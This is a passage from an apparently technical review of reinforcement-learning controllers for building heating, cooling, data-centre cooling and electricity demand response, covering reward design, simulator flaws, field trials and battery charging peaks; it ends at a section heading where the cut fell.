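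Keeping everything at the minimum is not a shortcut on a day when it leaves nobody uncomfortable. But a test on such a day cannot show whether a policy has learned to manage a building or only to turn everything down. Telling the two apart would take a test on a cold day, with a separate figure for comfort.

### One cold bedroom and the hours that do not count

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained controllers on a detailed model of an occupied three-storey house in Madrid. The controllers set the heat pump's water temperature and open or close the valve for each heating circuit. Their reward averages discomfort over the zones and puts a weight of 0.75 on energy. The team chose that weight after it reduced energy use without compromising comfort in preliminary tests.

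Over a simulated winter, the best policy, trained with a relative of SAC called TQC, kept most rooms within their comfort bands, but Bedroom 1 was up to 2 °C below its lower limit in the coldest months. This is consistent with the average hiding a room that was hard to heat, but the bedroom's heating circuit may also have been too weak. The team compared learned controllers only with each other, so it is unknown whether a conventional controller would have kept the bedroom warmer or used more energy.

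Google's benchmark counts comfort as perfect whenever a zone is empty. A cold start to the day reduces a controller's later reward, so it can still learn to warm the building before people arrive, but only if its planning horizon is long enough. Li and Zhang found that the benchmark's usual training setup applied two discount factors at once, 0.99 and 0.9, for a combined factor of 0.891 per five-minute step. This shortened the effective planning horizon from 8.3 hours to 46 minutes, which is much too short to prepare a large office for the morning.

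On the mild July day, correcting the mistake changed the cost by less than 1%. When Li and Zhang also doubled the weight on comfort, the policy began to preheat the building, and the cost was 3.6% higher than with the standard setup. The short horizon had therefore prevented preheating, which a designer who prioritizes comfort would want. It is still unknown how much the short horizon reduces comfort in winter.

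Savino, Razzano and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying deep reinforcement learning for low-level HVAC control in multi-zone buildings*, simulated four classrooms and a corridor at the Politecnico di Torino. Their baseline was stronger than most because it followed Guideline 36, a set of control sequences published by ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. They trained two controllers, one that receives the temperature of each room and one that receives only the total deviation from the comfort band. Under the schedule used for training, these used 16% and 14% less energy than the baseline in winter, and about 17% less in summer.

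Temperature violations rose slightly in summer, mostly in secondary spaces such as the corridor. A designer might well accept a slightly warm corridor for a 17% saving, which would make it an ordinary compromise. But the reward did not include that preference, because it weighted a degree in the corridor the same as a degree in a classroom.

The published reward also leaves out fan energy when the building is empty. The learned controllers ran the fans for longer and at lower speeds than the baseline, and used 2 to 9% more fan energy in winter. They may have exploited the hours when fan energy wasn't counted, or they may have needed more air because they shifted heating from the individual rooms to the central unit. The increase was small compared with the total saving.

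### Fresh air and humidity

A reward that omits air quality is most dangerous when the controller can change the supply of fresh air. Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues acknowledge that their reward omits air quality, and suggest adding a term for it during training or a limit during operation. In the California office, however, the policy sets only two temperatures, so it does not directly control how much outdoor air comes in.

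The Turin controllers set the fan speed and the dampers that mix outdoor air with air returning from the rooms. Warming outdoor air in January takes energy, so a reward based only on energy and temperature would favor closing the outdoor damper. Savino and colleagues prevented this with a squared penalty on carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million, which applied even when the building was empty. Carbon dioxide from people's breath builds up in a poorly ventilated room, so it is a convenient measure of stale air.

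With this penalty, the learned controllers saved energy and kept carbon dioxide under control. Under Guideline 36, the concentration occasionally passed 1,600 parts per million early in the day, probably because the fixed schedule started the ventilation too late. A learned controller can therefore improve both energy use and air quality when the reward covers both. However, the penalty uses a single carbon dioxide value for the whole building, while it counts temperature zone by zone, so a crowded classroom could have stale air while the overall value looks acceptable.

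Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a different solution, which removes air quality from the reward and enforces minimum ventilation outside the policy. The designer then has one fewer weight to choose, and the policy cannot reduce fresh air to save energy.

Few published studies report a trained controller cutting off the fresh air in a simulated building, and none of those described here does. This is weak evidence that it does not happen, because many studies would not detect it. For instance, the Moroccan simulation leaves out the moisture that people and their activities add to the air, and its reward covers only temperature, so the results would not have shown whether either policy left the houses damp.

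### Running hours and switching

In the Turin study, the heat pump ran for about 860 hours in January and February under one learned controller and 820 under the other, compared with 440 under Guideline 36. The winter saving came from running the heat pump longer at lower output, which replaced some of the less efficient electric heating in the individual rooms.

The reward contains no penalty for running time, so reaching the heat pump's service interval in half the time does not lower the controller's reward. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on the owner. Long, gentle running may well be easier on a compressor than frequent starts, and the energy saved may pay for the extra maintenance. But someone has to calculate this, and total running hours do not show how often the heat pump started.

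Frequent starts, known as short cycling, wear out compressors. Manjavacas and colleagues guarded against them by letting the policy act only every 30 minutes, an interval they chose after testing several. Ali and colleagues penalized valve movement and limited each change to 10 percentage points. Even so, when they ran the trained policy on live hotel data without letting it control anything, its recommendations jumped between extremes for one type of unit, which it had never trained on.

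Documented cases of a learned controller cycling a simulated compressor to save energy are hard to find, as are studies that count compressor starts at all. The risk is plausible because a reward without a penalty for compressor starts does not discourage frequent cycling, but its size in simulation is essentially unmeasured.

### When the simulator is wrong

A policy can also earn reward from a mistake in the simulator. Ali and colleagues come closest to documenting this in a building. They had no physical model of their hotels, so they built a simulator from the buildings' records. For any situation and valve position, it found the seven most similar moments in the records and used them to predict what would happen next.

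The existing controller had chosen every valve position in the log. It opened the cooling valves when rooms were hot, so open valves and hot rooms appeared together. On some units, the simulator reproduced this pattern instead of the valve's cooling effect. Its energy predictions were worse. Energy use rose as the valves opened in the real data, but fell in the simulator on 26 of 45 units, so more cooling appeared to use less energy.

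Policies trained from scratch also reached situations that the log did not cover, where the simulator's predictions were unreliable. The team added a rule that forced the energy predictions to move in the right direction, which cut the error over six hours to about a sixth of its previous value. They eventually abandoned the simulator and trained directly on the recorded data.

The team found the false relationship and policies in the poorly covered situations, but they do not describe a policy that raised its score by opening valves to "save" energy, so this is not quite a proven exploit. Clear published cases of such exploits seem to be rare for buildings. One reason may be that researchers who find such a flaw usually repair the simulator and report only the final version. Another may be that an exploit looks like a good result until someone tries the policy elsewhere.

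### What a simulated building cannot show

Simulated equipment usually performs better than real equipment. In the Moroccan study, the simulation uses idealized performance curves for the shared outdoor unit and leaves out the manufacturer's limits on heating some houses while cooling others. A policy can therefore rely on combinations of heating and cooling that a real unit would block or carry out badly.

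Simulated temperatures are also only approximate. Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues tuned their model of the California office to two days in July 2023 and tested it on a third. After tuning, its average error over 24 hours was 0.56 °C. It was too cold near the building's perimeter and, at least on the first floor, too warm in the interior. An error of that size hardly matters if a policy keeps rooms in the middle of the comfort band, but it can mean that rooms held at the edge are actually uncomfortable. The tests in October and November are also less convincing because the calibration used only summer data.

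Researchers can partly check for such problems by changing the simulated building. Manjavacas and colleagues gave a smaller house leakier walls, worse windows and different materials. Average discomfort stayed near 0.1 °C in most versions and reached about 0.5 °C in the worst, while energy use rose in all of them. These results are reassuring only about the errors that the team thought to include.

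Many simulations also repeat the same occupancy schedule every day. Savino and colleagues trained their controllers on a building in use from 8:00 to 19:45, then tested them with classes only in the afternoon or only in the morning. They retuned the Guideline 36 baseline for each new schedule but left the learned controllers unchanged. The table shows energy use relative to the baseline.

| Season and hours of use | Controller that sees each room | Controller that sees the total deviation |
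|---|---|---|
| Winter, full day | −16% | −14% |
| Winter, afternoon | +4% | 0% |
| Winter, morning | −4% | +1% |
| Summer, full day | −17% | −17% |
| Summer, afternoon | −19% | +10% |
| Summer, morning | −16% | −10% |

The winter savings almost disappeared. In summer, the controller that was given only the total deviation started cooling long before the afternoon classes. It used more energy than the baseline, and the rooms were too warm more often. Testing only one timetable would not have revealed these problems.

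Finally, simulated buildings have no occupants to complain when they are uncomfortable. Manjavacas and colleagues simulated people adjusting the thermostat by changing each room's target temperature at random, with a 5% chance at every step. This trains a policy to handle new targets, but real people usually turn up the heating because they are cold, so their changes show where the controller is failing. In the simulation, Zone 6 in Morocco could stay several degrees too warm for hundreds of hours without anyone opening a window or calling the manager.

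## What happened when learned controllers ran real buildings and data centres?

Learned controllers have run chiller plants, server rooms, a test office and an occupied house. Most of them saved energy, and their operators reported few violations, but there have not been many trials. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, found 104 papers that tested either method on real heating and cooling equipment. Ninety tested model predictive control, 16 tested RL, and two of these tested both. Another 638 papers on RL for heating and cooling had no field test, so only about one RL paper in forty included one.

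### Two chiller plants

DeepMind, Google and Trane ran two of the best-documented trials, each at a different cooling plant. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, and the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days.

Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller was still affecting the plant. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers only within each group. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules before the trials, so the savings at an ordinary plant might be larger.

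Some of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder, which harmed no one. This sent colder water to the chillers, so they needed less power. The savings were largest in cool weather and at low loads. On hot, busy days the machines ran close to capacity, so the controller had few options. The trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, so they are weaker evidence about midsummer.

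The team concluded that the occupants were as comfortable as before, because the plant stayed within its limits about as often as it had under the rules. This evidence is indirect, since the limits applied to plant measurements such as water temperature and flow, and the team reports no survey of the people in the buildings.

### How the controller discarded actions

The team used strict limits instead of weighted penalties because it was very hard to get the facility managers to put a weight on each kind of violation. It treated the 59 limits on actions differently from the 24 on measurements.

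The controller could guarantee the limits on actions, because the program generated only candidates that obeyed them. Limits on measurements depend on what the plant does next, so they required a prediction. Ten neural networks, identical except for their random starting weights and the order of their training data, predicted the highest or lowest value that each limited measurement would reach in the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit u, a candidate survived only if

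μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.6 °F. With a standard deviation of 0.3 the candidate passes, and with 0.6 the program discards it. The controller therefore keeps further from a limit when its networks disagree, which tends to happen where data are scarce. Even the occasional exploratory actions had to pass this test.

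The margin protects against uncertainty only when it shows up as disagreement among the ten networks. All ten learn from the same thermometers, so a faulty reading could lead them to make the same mistake, which the margin would not cover.

### Limits that left nothing to do

The managers had never needed to write their requirements as inequalities, and some were complicated. One upper temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some of them live measurements and others values that the manager had chosen and might change later.

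Limits that might each be sensible alone also conflicted in some conditions. When no action satisfied all of them, the controller had nothing to send, and control returned to the rule-based system while engineers worked out which limits were incompatible and which ones the plant needed.

Several times, the team relaxed a limit because the rule-based controller already broke it. This carries a risk, because fixed rules may take a forbidden action only in certain conditions, while an optimizer will take it whenever it saves energy. The old controller's record is good evidence that the action is sometimes safe, but weaker evidence that it is safe to take routinely.

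### Why fixed rules chose the number of chillers

The number of chillers running has a large effect on energy use. At one plant, running two chillers used more power than running one when the load was about 200 tons of cooling (700 kW), but less when the load was 800 tons. A learned controller could have saved energy by choosing the right number of chillers for the load.

Because of the two-hour limit on switching, the controller needed to predict whether the other chillers could carry the load for that long before it turned one off, but its networks forecast only 15 minutes ahead. A forecast that short can show the saving from switching off a chiller but miss a shortage of cooling an hour later. Longer forecasts for all actions would have been unsuitable for some, such as changing the water flow, which takes effect within about five minutes.

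The team therefore used engineering knowledge and past data to write rules for how many chillers to run, and left the remaining settings to the learned part. They also did not let it choose the order in which chillers take turns, because the limits on that order covered several weeks. These were sensible choices, but they mean the trials provide no evidence on whether a learned controller would wear out chillers by switching them too often.

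### The 47 °F setpoint

At one of the plants, the chillers' faulty thermometers read 2 °F higher than the master thermometer. The 45 °F limit applied to the master thermometer, so the controller learned a setpoint of 47 °F for the chillers. The higher setpoint saved energy because the water was cooled less.

A disagreement between two thermometers does not reveal which one is wrong. The table shows the true water temperature in either case.

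| Accurate thermometer | True temperature at a 45 °F setpoint | True temperature at a 47 °F setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 43 °F | 45 °F |
| Chiller's own | 45 °F | 47 °F |

If the master is accurate, the old setpoint wasted energy by overcooling the water, and the learned one corrects this. If the chiller's thermometer is accurate, the old setpoint was right, and the learned one lets the water run 2 °F above the real limit. In both cases the plant's records would show 47 °F at the chiller and 45 °F at the master. If the master reads m degrees above the true temperature, the controller delivers water at 45 − m.

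Luo and colleagues have some grounds for treating the master thermometer as accurate, because their records show chiller thermometers that drifted and then jumped when someone recalibrated them. They also note that the two kinds of thermometer sit at slightly different places and need not agree exactly. But the controller would have learned the same setpoint with a faulty master, because its limit applied only to the master reading.

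Recalibrating the chiller thermometers creates a further problem. Once they read correctly, a setpoint of 47 °F produces water at 47 °F, but the networks' predictions could still include the old offset for a while, because the team retrained them each day on all the data collected so far. An accurate master thermometer would show any resulting temperature violation, but only an independent measurement would reveal a fault in the master.

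### Two thousand hours in a data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues tested a learned controller in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). It ran for more than 2,000 hours in total during 2024. Every five minutes it set the fan speed and water valve of the units that blow cold air into the room. The operator let it control only four units per room at first, then six, and finally all 10 or 11.

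The team used offline RL, training the policy only on 15 to 20 months of records. This avoids experiments on live servers, but a policy trained this way can overrate actions missing from the records. The team therefore penalized the policy for straying far from recorded actions and trained it on top of a model of how heat moves through the room.

The reward charged for fan power, for valve opening and for heat. The penalty on each temperature T in the cold aisles, where servers draw in their air, was proportional to

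ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)),

where ρ is the safety threshold. This equals about 0.13 at two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.13 at two degrees above it. Because the penalty begins before the limit, the policy has less reason to hold the air right at the edge than it would under a penalty that starts at the limit.

Cooling energy per unit of server energy fell by 14 to 21% compared with the existing PID loops, and the team observed no temperature violations. In a two-day comparison, the cold aisles were slightly cooler than before, so the saving on those days did not come from letting the servers' air warm up.

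These percentages cover only the equipment inside the rooms. In the first room, that equipment used about 4.4% as much power as the servers, so a 21% saving came to about 1% of server power. The controller slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly wider, which could increase the load on the chillers outside. Zhan and colleagues checked for this and found that pump speed and water temperature stayed steady when the controller took over. They do not report the chillers' energy use, and a small increase would be hard to detect from those two readings.

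The team ran several controllers in a physical test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, for six hours at each of three loads, with a stricter air temperature limit of 22 °C. Two rival RL methods, one of them designed for data centres, saved energy but did poorly at keeping the air below the limit.

It is less certain that the rival controllers were taking a shortcut, because the team does not report whether the heat raised their rewards. The team's own method stayed under the limit with the default penalty on heat and with penalties five and ten times as large. If the rivals trained on the same reward, a low penalty was probably not the only reason they exceeded the limit.

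### A room held just below its limit

The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS deliberately let a learned controller use up a safety margin, as described in *A TELUS AI agent approached sustainability like a chess game* (Woods, 2021). The usual program cooled a data room by four degrees whenever the room approached its upper temperature limit. In a simulator, the learned controller let the room warm through the morning and then held it just under the limit with short bursts of cooling. On days with a hot forecast, it also brought in outside air from about five in the morning to delay using the expensive compressor. Energy use fell by 2 to 15%.

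TELUS then tried the controller in a real room with one server and one cooling unit. Woods reports that the test validated the simulation but gives no temperatures or energy figures, so the published evidence for this behavior comes mainly from the simulator.

Woods reasons that one degree below the limit is as acceptable as four. Both meet the limit as written, but if the cooling fails and the room warms at a steady rate, a room one degree below the limit reaches it in a quarter of the time that a room four degrees below would take. Whether this was an ordinary compromise or an unsafe shortcut depends on whether the people who respond to cooling failures knew about the change and accepted it.

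### A hot day in a test office

*Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure. The team tested a rule-based controller and a learned one in a 60-square-metre office at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Heated mannequins stood in for six workers, and the team released carbon dioxide to imitate their breath. The rule-based controller ran for 22 days and the learned one for nine.

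The learned controller used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each available action and picks the one with the highest estimate. During working hours it had four actions, each combining an outdoor air damper opening of 20% or 100% with a chilled water temperature of 6.7 or 10 °C.

On mild days the learned controller opened the damper, cooled the room with outdoor air and used about 17% less energy than rule-based control. Carbon dioxide levels also fell, but the reward did not include air quality. They fell because outdoor air happened to be the lowest-energy way to cool in mild weather. In hot weather the same reward favors closing the damper, and only the designers' fixed 20% minimum would keep fresh air coming in.

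Two of the nine days were hot. On one of them, the controller chose the warmer water in the morning to save energy and did not switch to cooler water when the afternoon became hot. The room grew too warm, and after an hour a separate safety algorithm lowered the water temperature.

The reward suggests that this was an error, although it looks like a shortcut. The reward subtracted 2.5 for each degree outside the permitted range and 1 for each kWh, and the equipment seldom used more than 0.25 kWh per 15-minute step. Once the room was more than 0.1 degrees too warm, the temperature penalty was therefore usually larger than anything the controller could gain by using no energy. Guo and colleagues could not fully explain the failure, but they suspect too few hot days in training, a simulator that rarely reached such conditions and unstable learning.

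They then compared DQN with DDPG in a simulation of the same office, this time with 48 actions for DQN and continuous settings for DDPG. DQN used 74% more energy and let the humidity exceed 60% for 17.4% of occupied hours, compared with 6.5% for DDPG. DDPG looks better, but the team never ran it on the real equipment. That is a reason for caution, because DQN had also trained in a calibrated simulator before its hot-day failure in the office.

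### One month in an occupied house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested an RL controller and an MPC controller for about a month each in a 1920s house in Indiana. Both adjusted the thermostat of a heat pump with electric backup heating. The family living there complained. They preferred 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C otherwise, an average of 19.5 °C.

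| | Thermostat alone | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Energy saving, adjusted for weather | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Saving after removing the effect of a cooler house | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Predicted share of dissatisfied people | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

More than half of RL's saving therefore came from keeping the house cooler. A little of that saving was legitimate, because the thermostat alone had kept the house slightly warmer than the family wanted. A standard comfort formula gives the predicted share of dissatisfied people, and engineers usually accept up to 10%. The savings are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for RL is about 3 to 38%, and the data do not show a reliable difference between the two controllers.

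On a cold day, RL kept the house one to two degrees below the preferred temperature, even though the published reward penalised the cold far more than the energy saved was worth. The reward charged $3 for each degree away from the preferred temperature for an hour, so one degree too cold for a day cost $72. RL used 13.5 kWh less than the thermostat alone that day, which saved about $2 at the reward's rate of $0.15 per kWh. The reward also charged $0.80 per kW of peak demand, but making up the difference would take a cut of nearly 90 kW, and under the thermostat the house used only 93 kWh in the whole day. Mulayim and colleagues attribute the cold house to the reward's weight on comfort, but by their own figures that weight was not too low.

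A better explanation is that the controller planned with a simpler internal cost function, which it had learned by imitating the old thermostat and which the reward corrected only gradually. The function's weight on temperature began near zero and rose quickly after a cold start, but its penalty on backup heat stayed high throughout. The thermostat also used its own sensor, in a different place from the controller's, and often stopped the heating too early. The lower energy use was then partly a side effect of insufficient heating. Neither the family nor anyone looking only at the bill could have told this apart from a deliberate trade of comfort for lower energy use.

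The family reported discomfort three times. The first was on the second day, when the house was quite cold. The other two times, the house was at 18 °C, the preferred temperature for that hour, so the reward recorded no discomfort. A hard limit stopped both controllers from choosing a setpoint below 17 °C. This kept the house from getting dangerously cold but could not make it comfortable.

### Was it reinforcement learning?

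The Indiana controller learned from data but planned 24 hours ahead with a model of the house, much as MPC does. Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary between MPC and this kind of RL blurry. The boundary is also blurry for the best-known success in the field, the cooling of Google's data centres.

Luo and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning and describe it as similar to the one Google had used in its data centres with eight safety mechanisms around it. Zhan and colleagues, however, list a 2018 Google method as model predictive control, a term also used in the title of the paper that describes it. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing two systems, because the method Zhan and colleagues cite controls the air in server rooms, while the one Luo and colleagues built on controls the cooling plant.

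The chiller-plant controller can be described as either MPC or RL. It searched through predicted results every five minutes, which resembles MPC. But it also experimented on the plant and used data from its own actions to improve its choices, which is the core of RL.

The results from Luo and colleagues are weak evidence about the safety of the neural-network policies in most simulation studies. Their controller searched through candidate actions, so it had an obvious place to enforce limits, just before choosing an action. They avoided using a neural network that turns measurements directly into an action, partly because their limits were complicated and such a network has no obvious place to enforce them.

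### Savings borrowed from the room next door

Field trials can also report savings that never happened. If a controller lets one room cool down, heat flows in from the neighboring rooms, whose own heating then has to work harder. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, calculated the size of this error. When all the rooms pay the same, slowly changing price for heat,

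overstatement ÷ true saving = α₁₂ ÷ α₁₀,

where α₁₂ is how readily heat passes between the room and its neighbors, and α₁₀ is how readily it passes between the room and the outdoors. For a room with no outside surfaces, α₁₀ is zero and the whole apparent saving is fictitious.

In a simulated example, a controller ran one quarter of a small building during a cold week in Indiana. Heating that quarter cost $1.83 less, an apparent saving of 18%, but heating the rest cost $1.21 more, so the whole building saved $0.62, or 1.5%.

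Of the 80 commercial field papers in the earlier review, 46 tested a controller in only part of a building, and none of those explicitly corrected for heat from neighboring rooms. A learned controller whose reward counts only its own room's energy use can increase its reward by underheating an inner room and relying on heat from next door. If the neighboring rooms' heating cannot keep up, they get cold too, and this does not appear in the controller's data.

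Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71% of the field papers used methods that could give unreliable results. They recommend testing for at least a week, and ideally a month or more, against a measured baseline in the same building. In the other 29% of papers, which cover model predictive control as well as reinforcement learning, cost savings averaged 13% in commercial buildings and 16% in homes.

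### Why so few reported violations?

| Trial | Time under learned control | What the team checked | Reported problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Alternate days for three months at each of two plants | 24 plant measurements | Limits crossed about as often as under the rules |
| Zhan and colleagues | Over 2,000 hours | Air temperature in server rooms | None in the data centre |
| Woods | Not stated | Temperature of one room | None |
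| Guo and colleagues | 9 days | Room temperature, carbon dioxide | Overheating on a hot day |
| Mulayim and colleagues | About a month | Indoor temperature, reports from the family | Cold house, three reports of discomfort |

The controllers may have been safe. The data-centre trial is the best evidence for that, but it lasted only 2,000 hours, less than three months. If violations happened at random and at a constant rate, seeing none in that time would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 3 per 2,000 hours, or about 13 a year. Short trials are even less informative about rare conditions. The Berkeley controller had only two hot days, and it failed on at least one of them.

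Only the Indiana team asked people how they felt, and it received complaints even when the temperature was exactly as requested. The chiller plant results would not have shown any similar complaints from the buildings those plants served.

Selective publication is plausible but hard to measure. A company that stops a failing trial has little reason to write about it. The TELUS account is a promotional article, and a data-centre company part-funded the Chinese trial and supplied some of its authors. Selection can also happen before a trial begins. Zhan and colleagues first screened their policies on recorded data, and they kept the rival methods out of the data centre because their safety was uncertain. The policy that ran for 2,000 trouble-free hours had therefore already passed several tests, and the rivals' overheating was seen only in the test room. However, the Berkeley and Indiana teams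 published their failures in full.

Tight limits on the controllers are probably the main reason for these results. The chiller-plant controller had 83 limits and could not change how many chillers ran. The Berkeley controller had four actions and was backed by a safety algorithm, the Indiana controller could not go below 17 °C, and the data-centre operator handed over its cooling units a few at a time. The trials are good evidence that a learned controller can save energy within such restrictions, but poor evidence of what the same policy would do without them. No owner is likely to allow an unrestricted trial in an occupied building, so most evidence about that will keep coming from simulators and test rooms.

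## What goes wrong when learned controllers shift electricity demand?

The controllers described so far were mostly designed to reduce energy use. In demand response, a controller shifts or cuts a building's electricity use when supply is short or prices are high. It can cool an office before prices rise in the afternoon, heat a water tank at night, delay charging a car, or charge a battery when electricity is cheap and discharge it when electricity is expensive.

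The signal is usually a price. The controller receives the tariff, often for the day ahead, and its reward becomes

reward = −price × energy − w × discomfort.

Some controllers also receive direct requests to temporarily change electricity use. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) rewards a heating controller in a Swiss apartment using separate terms for comfort, price and failing to meet such a request. The designers had to set four weights, which range from 0.8 to 20.

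### Fifty batteries and one cheap hour

In *The overlooked price feedback*, Hirth (2026) simulates 100 German houses that share one transformer, the device that lowers the grid's voltage for a neighborhood. Without batteries, their combined load peaks at 169 kW on a February evening. Up to 50 of the houses then get a battery that charges at 4 kW.

This example uses those figures, but the prices and night-time load are invented. Suppose the houses draw 100 kW all night, and power costs 10 cents per kWh at 3 a.m. and 11 cents at 2 a.m. and 4 a.m. Each of the 50 batteries needs 4 kWh.

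| | Load at 2 a.m. | Load at 3 a.m. | Load at 4 a.m. | Total cost of charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No batteries | 100 kW | 100 kW | 100 kW | – |
| Every battery charges at 3 a.m. | 100 kW | 300 kW | 100 kW | €20.00 |
| Charging spread over three hours | 167 kW | 167 kW | 167 kW | €21.33 |

Charging at 3 a.m. is cheapest for each home, saving 4 cents compared with the hour before or after. But when all 50 homes charge then, their combined load is 78% above the old evening peak. Spreading out the charging would keep the load just below that peak and cost the 50 homes €1.33 more in total. The controllers have no incentive to do this, because each one's reward covers only its own home's bill and leaves out the transformer's limit.

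In *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks* (2026), Hirth gives the general formula for prices that stay fixed:

new peak = B + n × p,

where B is the other load in the cheapest hour, n is the number of batteries and p is the charging power of each. In the example, the eighteenth battery pushes the load above 169 kW. In the full simulation, new peaks appeared once 15 to 20% of households had a battery. At 50%, the average load in the highest 1% of hours was 83% above its level without batteries.

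The simulated homes used an optimizer with perfect foresight rather than RL. But the objective causes the peak, so a well-trained RL policy with the same reward would probably create it too. Separately trained policies might differ enough to spread out the charging a little, but not if a company installs the same policy in every home on a street.

### When the price responds

Fifty batteries are too few to change a national electricity price, but when millions charge in the cheapest hour, they raise its price until other hours are just as cheap, which spreads the charging out. When Hirth included this effect, the same batteries lowered the local peak by 6% instead of raising it by 83%.

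The difference is also large for electric cars. In *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (2026), Hirth gave half of the households a car that charges at 11 kW when power is cheap. After adjusting for the cars' extra consumption, the peak rose by 260% when prices were fixed and by 5% when they responded to demand. Only 4 of the 38 earlier car simulations in that review included this price response, and none of the 18 home-battery simulations did. Most published simulations therefore probably exaggerate the problem for a country where batteries and cars are evenly spread.

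The price cannot help when a tariff sets its cheap hours months in advance. It also helps less where batteries cluster. For a simple V-shaped dip in national demand, Hirth derives

local charging peak = s × √(rE),

where E is the energy that flexible devices across the country take up during the dip, s is the neighborhood's share of it, and r is how steeply demand falls and rises around the dip. If one neighborhood doubles its batteries while the rest of the country stays the same, s doubles and so does the local charging peak.

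New peaks have also appeared in real homes. Hirth cites a randomized British trial with 708 battery installations in low-income households, on a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. The average home's draw from the grid peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% above its old evening peak. By Hirth's count, five of six field studies on electric cars also found a new peak. These studies are evidence about the incentive to shift demand rather than about RL in particular.

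Learning could make the timing of demand less stable. *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (2026) models customers who pay for what they use in the system's peak hour. When they take the longer history into account, they reduce the peak consistently. When they respond only to the latest outcome, they reduce it less reliably and can even raise it if they have little flexibility. Policies that companies retrain on last week's prices could react in the same way, moving every home's electricity use to last week's quiet hour at once.

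### Too warm when power is dear

A building can store cold in its walls and floors, so a controller can cool it before electricity becomes expensive and then let it warm up. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Building Demand Response* (Sanchez and Cai, 2024) simulated this in an office that pays 22.2 cents per kWh from noon to 6 p.m. and 7.7 cents at other times. The table converts the paper's discomfort figures to Kelvin-hours. Savings are relative to a controller that minimizes energy use within the comfort band.

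| Controller | Cost saving | Energy use | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest energy within the band | – | 172 kWh | 0 K h |
| MPC, lowest cost within the band | 20% | 191 kWh | 0 K h |
| PPO, comfort weight 0.01 | 36% | 159 kWh | 113 K h |
| PPO, comfort weight 0.1 | 36% | 173 kWh | 47 K h |
| PPO, comfort weight 1 | 8% | 166 kWh | 4 K h |
| Constrained training | 23% | 210 kWh | 3 K h |

The MPC controller had a perfect model and perfect forecasts, so the 20% it saved is roughly the most that a controller can save without leaving the comfort band. The two PPO policies saved 36%, and much of the extra saving must have come from leaving that band. This is an observed shortcut, at least in simulation.

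The energy figures also suggest that the discomfort came from the office getting too warm. Cooling it too far in the morning would have used extra energy, but the policy with the lowest weight used less than the lowest-energy controller. The policy may also have precooled the office past the comfort band, but these totals do not show it. In an occupied office, people might override the thermostat and cancel the cut.

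Constrained training, which limits total discomfort instead of penalizing it in the reward, avoided most of the discomfort but used 22% more energy than the lowest-energy controller. In a follow-up with ten random starts, *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies* (2025), Sanchez and Cai found an average cost saving of 12% with neural networks and 16% with a simpler linear policy. The linear policy used 30% more energy than the lowest-energy controller. MPC saved 22.5% of the cost with only 5% more energy, so most of the linear policy's extra electricity was unnecessary. Owners who want a lower bill may not mind the extra use, but those who joined the scheme to cut emissions might, and the reward does not include emissions.

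*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control* (2022) reports a milder version of the same trade-off. An RL controller that responded to prices had a lower average cost per step than a baseline RL controller (0.32 cents, down from 0.47), but its largest comfort deviation was 1.08 °C, up from 0.21 °C. A model predictive controller reached almost the same cost with a largest deviation of 0.85 °C, so the loss of comfort again came mostly from the objective rather than from the use of RL.

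In *Comparative Analysis of Model-Free and Model-Based HVAC Control for Residential Demand Response*, Kurte, Amasyali and colleagues (2021) rewarded a deep Q-network policy only for low cost, not for comfort, but let it choose only setpoints between 70 and 74 °F (21 and 23 °C). Over a simulated July in Tennessee, the policy achieved on average 62% of the daily cost saving of model predictive control.

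That average leaves out the days on which RL cost more than a fixed setpoint. The monthly totals include those days and show savings of 19.5% for RL and 30.4% for MPC. RL achieved 64% of MPC's saving over the month, so leaving out the bad days did not make RL look better. Most of the gap came from the expensive hours, when RL used 102 kWh and MPC used 82 kWh. Kurte and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few hot days. The policy gained no reward by missing these savings, so this was an error rather than a shortcut.

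The one-month trial in Indiana by Mulayim and colleagues did not test the response to changing prices, so it cannot show whether real houses get too warm or too cold when electricity is expensive.

### A car or a water tank that is not ready

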